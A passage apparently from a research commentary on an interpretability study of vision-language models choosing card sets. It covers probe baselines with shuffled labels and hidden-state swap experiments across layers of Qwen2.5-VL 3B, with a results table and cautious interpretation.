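The shuffled-label results don't settle this either. They come from the correctness probes, at layers chosen beforehand, and their average AUCs lie between 0.48 and 0.53. The shuffle cannot reveal memorisation, but it shows how noisy some of the estimates are. LLaVA-OneVision 7B chose the right set in only about 19 of 400 eight-card pictures, and its correctness probe had an AUC of 0.596. With shuffled labels, the AUC had a standard deviation of 0.148, so a value that high could easily arise by chance.

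### Repairing a choice with states from a successful run

Dai and colleagues also swapped hidden states between runs. They altered each picture to make one item outside the correct set look attractive, giving it a low cost, a low weight and the required colour, but kept it incompatible with the others and left the correct set unchanged. For Qwen2.5-VL 3B, they found 99 pairs with four cards in which the model answered the original picture correctly and the altered one incorrectly. The hidden states for each altered picture came from either a matched donor, which was its own original, or a mismatched donor, which was another correctly answered picture with a different correct set.

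Replacing the states at all prompt positions after the first layer with those of the matched donor corrected 96% of the errors, while using the mismatched donor's states corrected none. Both results are expected, because replacing the whole prompt this early is almost the same as showing the model the donor's picture. A matched donor should therefore bring back the right answer, and a mismatched donor should bring in its own answer, which is wrong for the altered picture. The contrast shows that an arbitrary disturbance would not have corrected the errors. Counting how often the model gave the mismatched donor's answer would have shown more directly that the states carry a particular choice.

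The later layers are more informative. Layers are numbered from 0 here, and the last is layer 35.

| States replaced (four cards) | Layer 0 | Layer 24 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompt positions, matched donor | 96% | 88% | 3% |
| All prompt positions, mismatched donor | 0% | Near 0% | 2% |
| Image positions, matched minus mismatched | 96 points | 37 points | – |
| Text positions, matched minus mismatched | None | 36 points | – |

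At layer 24, replacing the states at only the image positions or only the text positions corrected far fewer errors than replacing both, so the information needed for the right choice was spread across both. At layer 27, even replacing the states at all of these positions had almost no effect. The model writes its choice as a short list after the prompt, and the experiment did not replace the states at the positions of that list. By layer 27, the needed information from the prompt had probably already reached them.

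The swaps show that the later layers can produce the right set from states in a successful run. Because those states came from outside the failed run, the swaps do not show that the failed run had found the set but did not use it. The failed run may have held all the facts without combining them. In a further test, Dai and colleagues passed structured facts from the cards to a program that worked out the valid set, and this corrected difficult choices that the models had got wrong.
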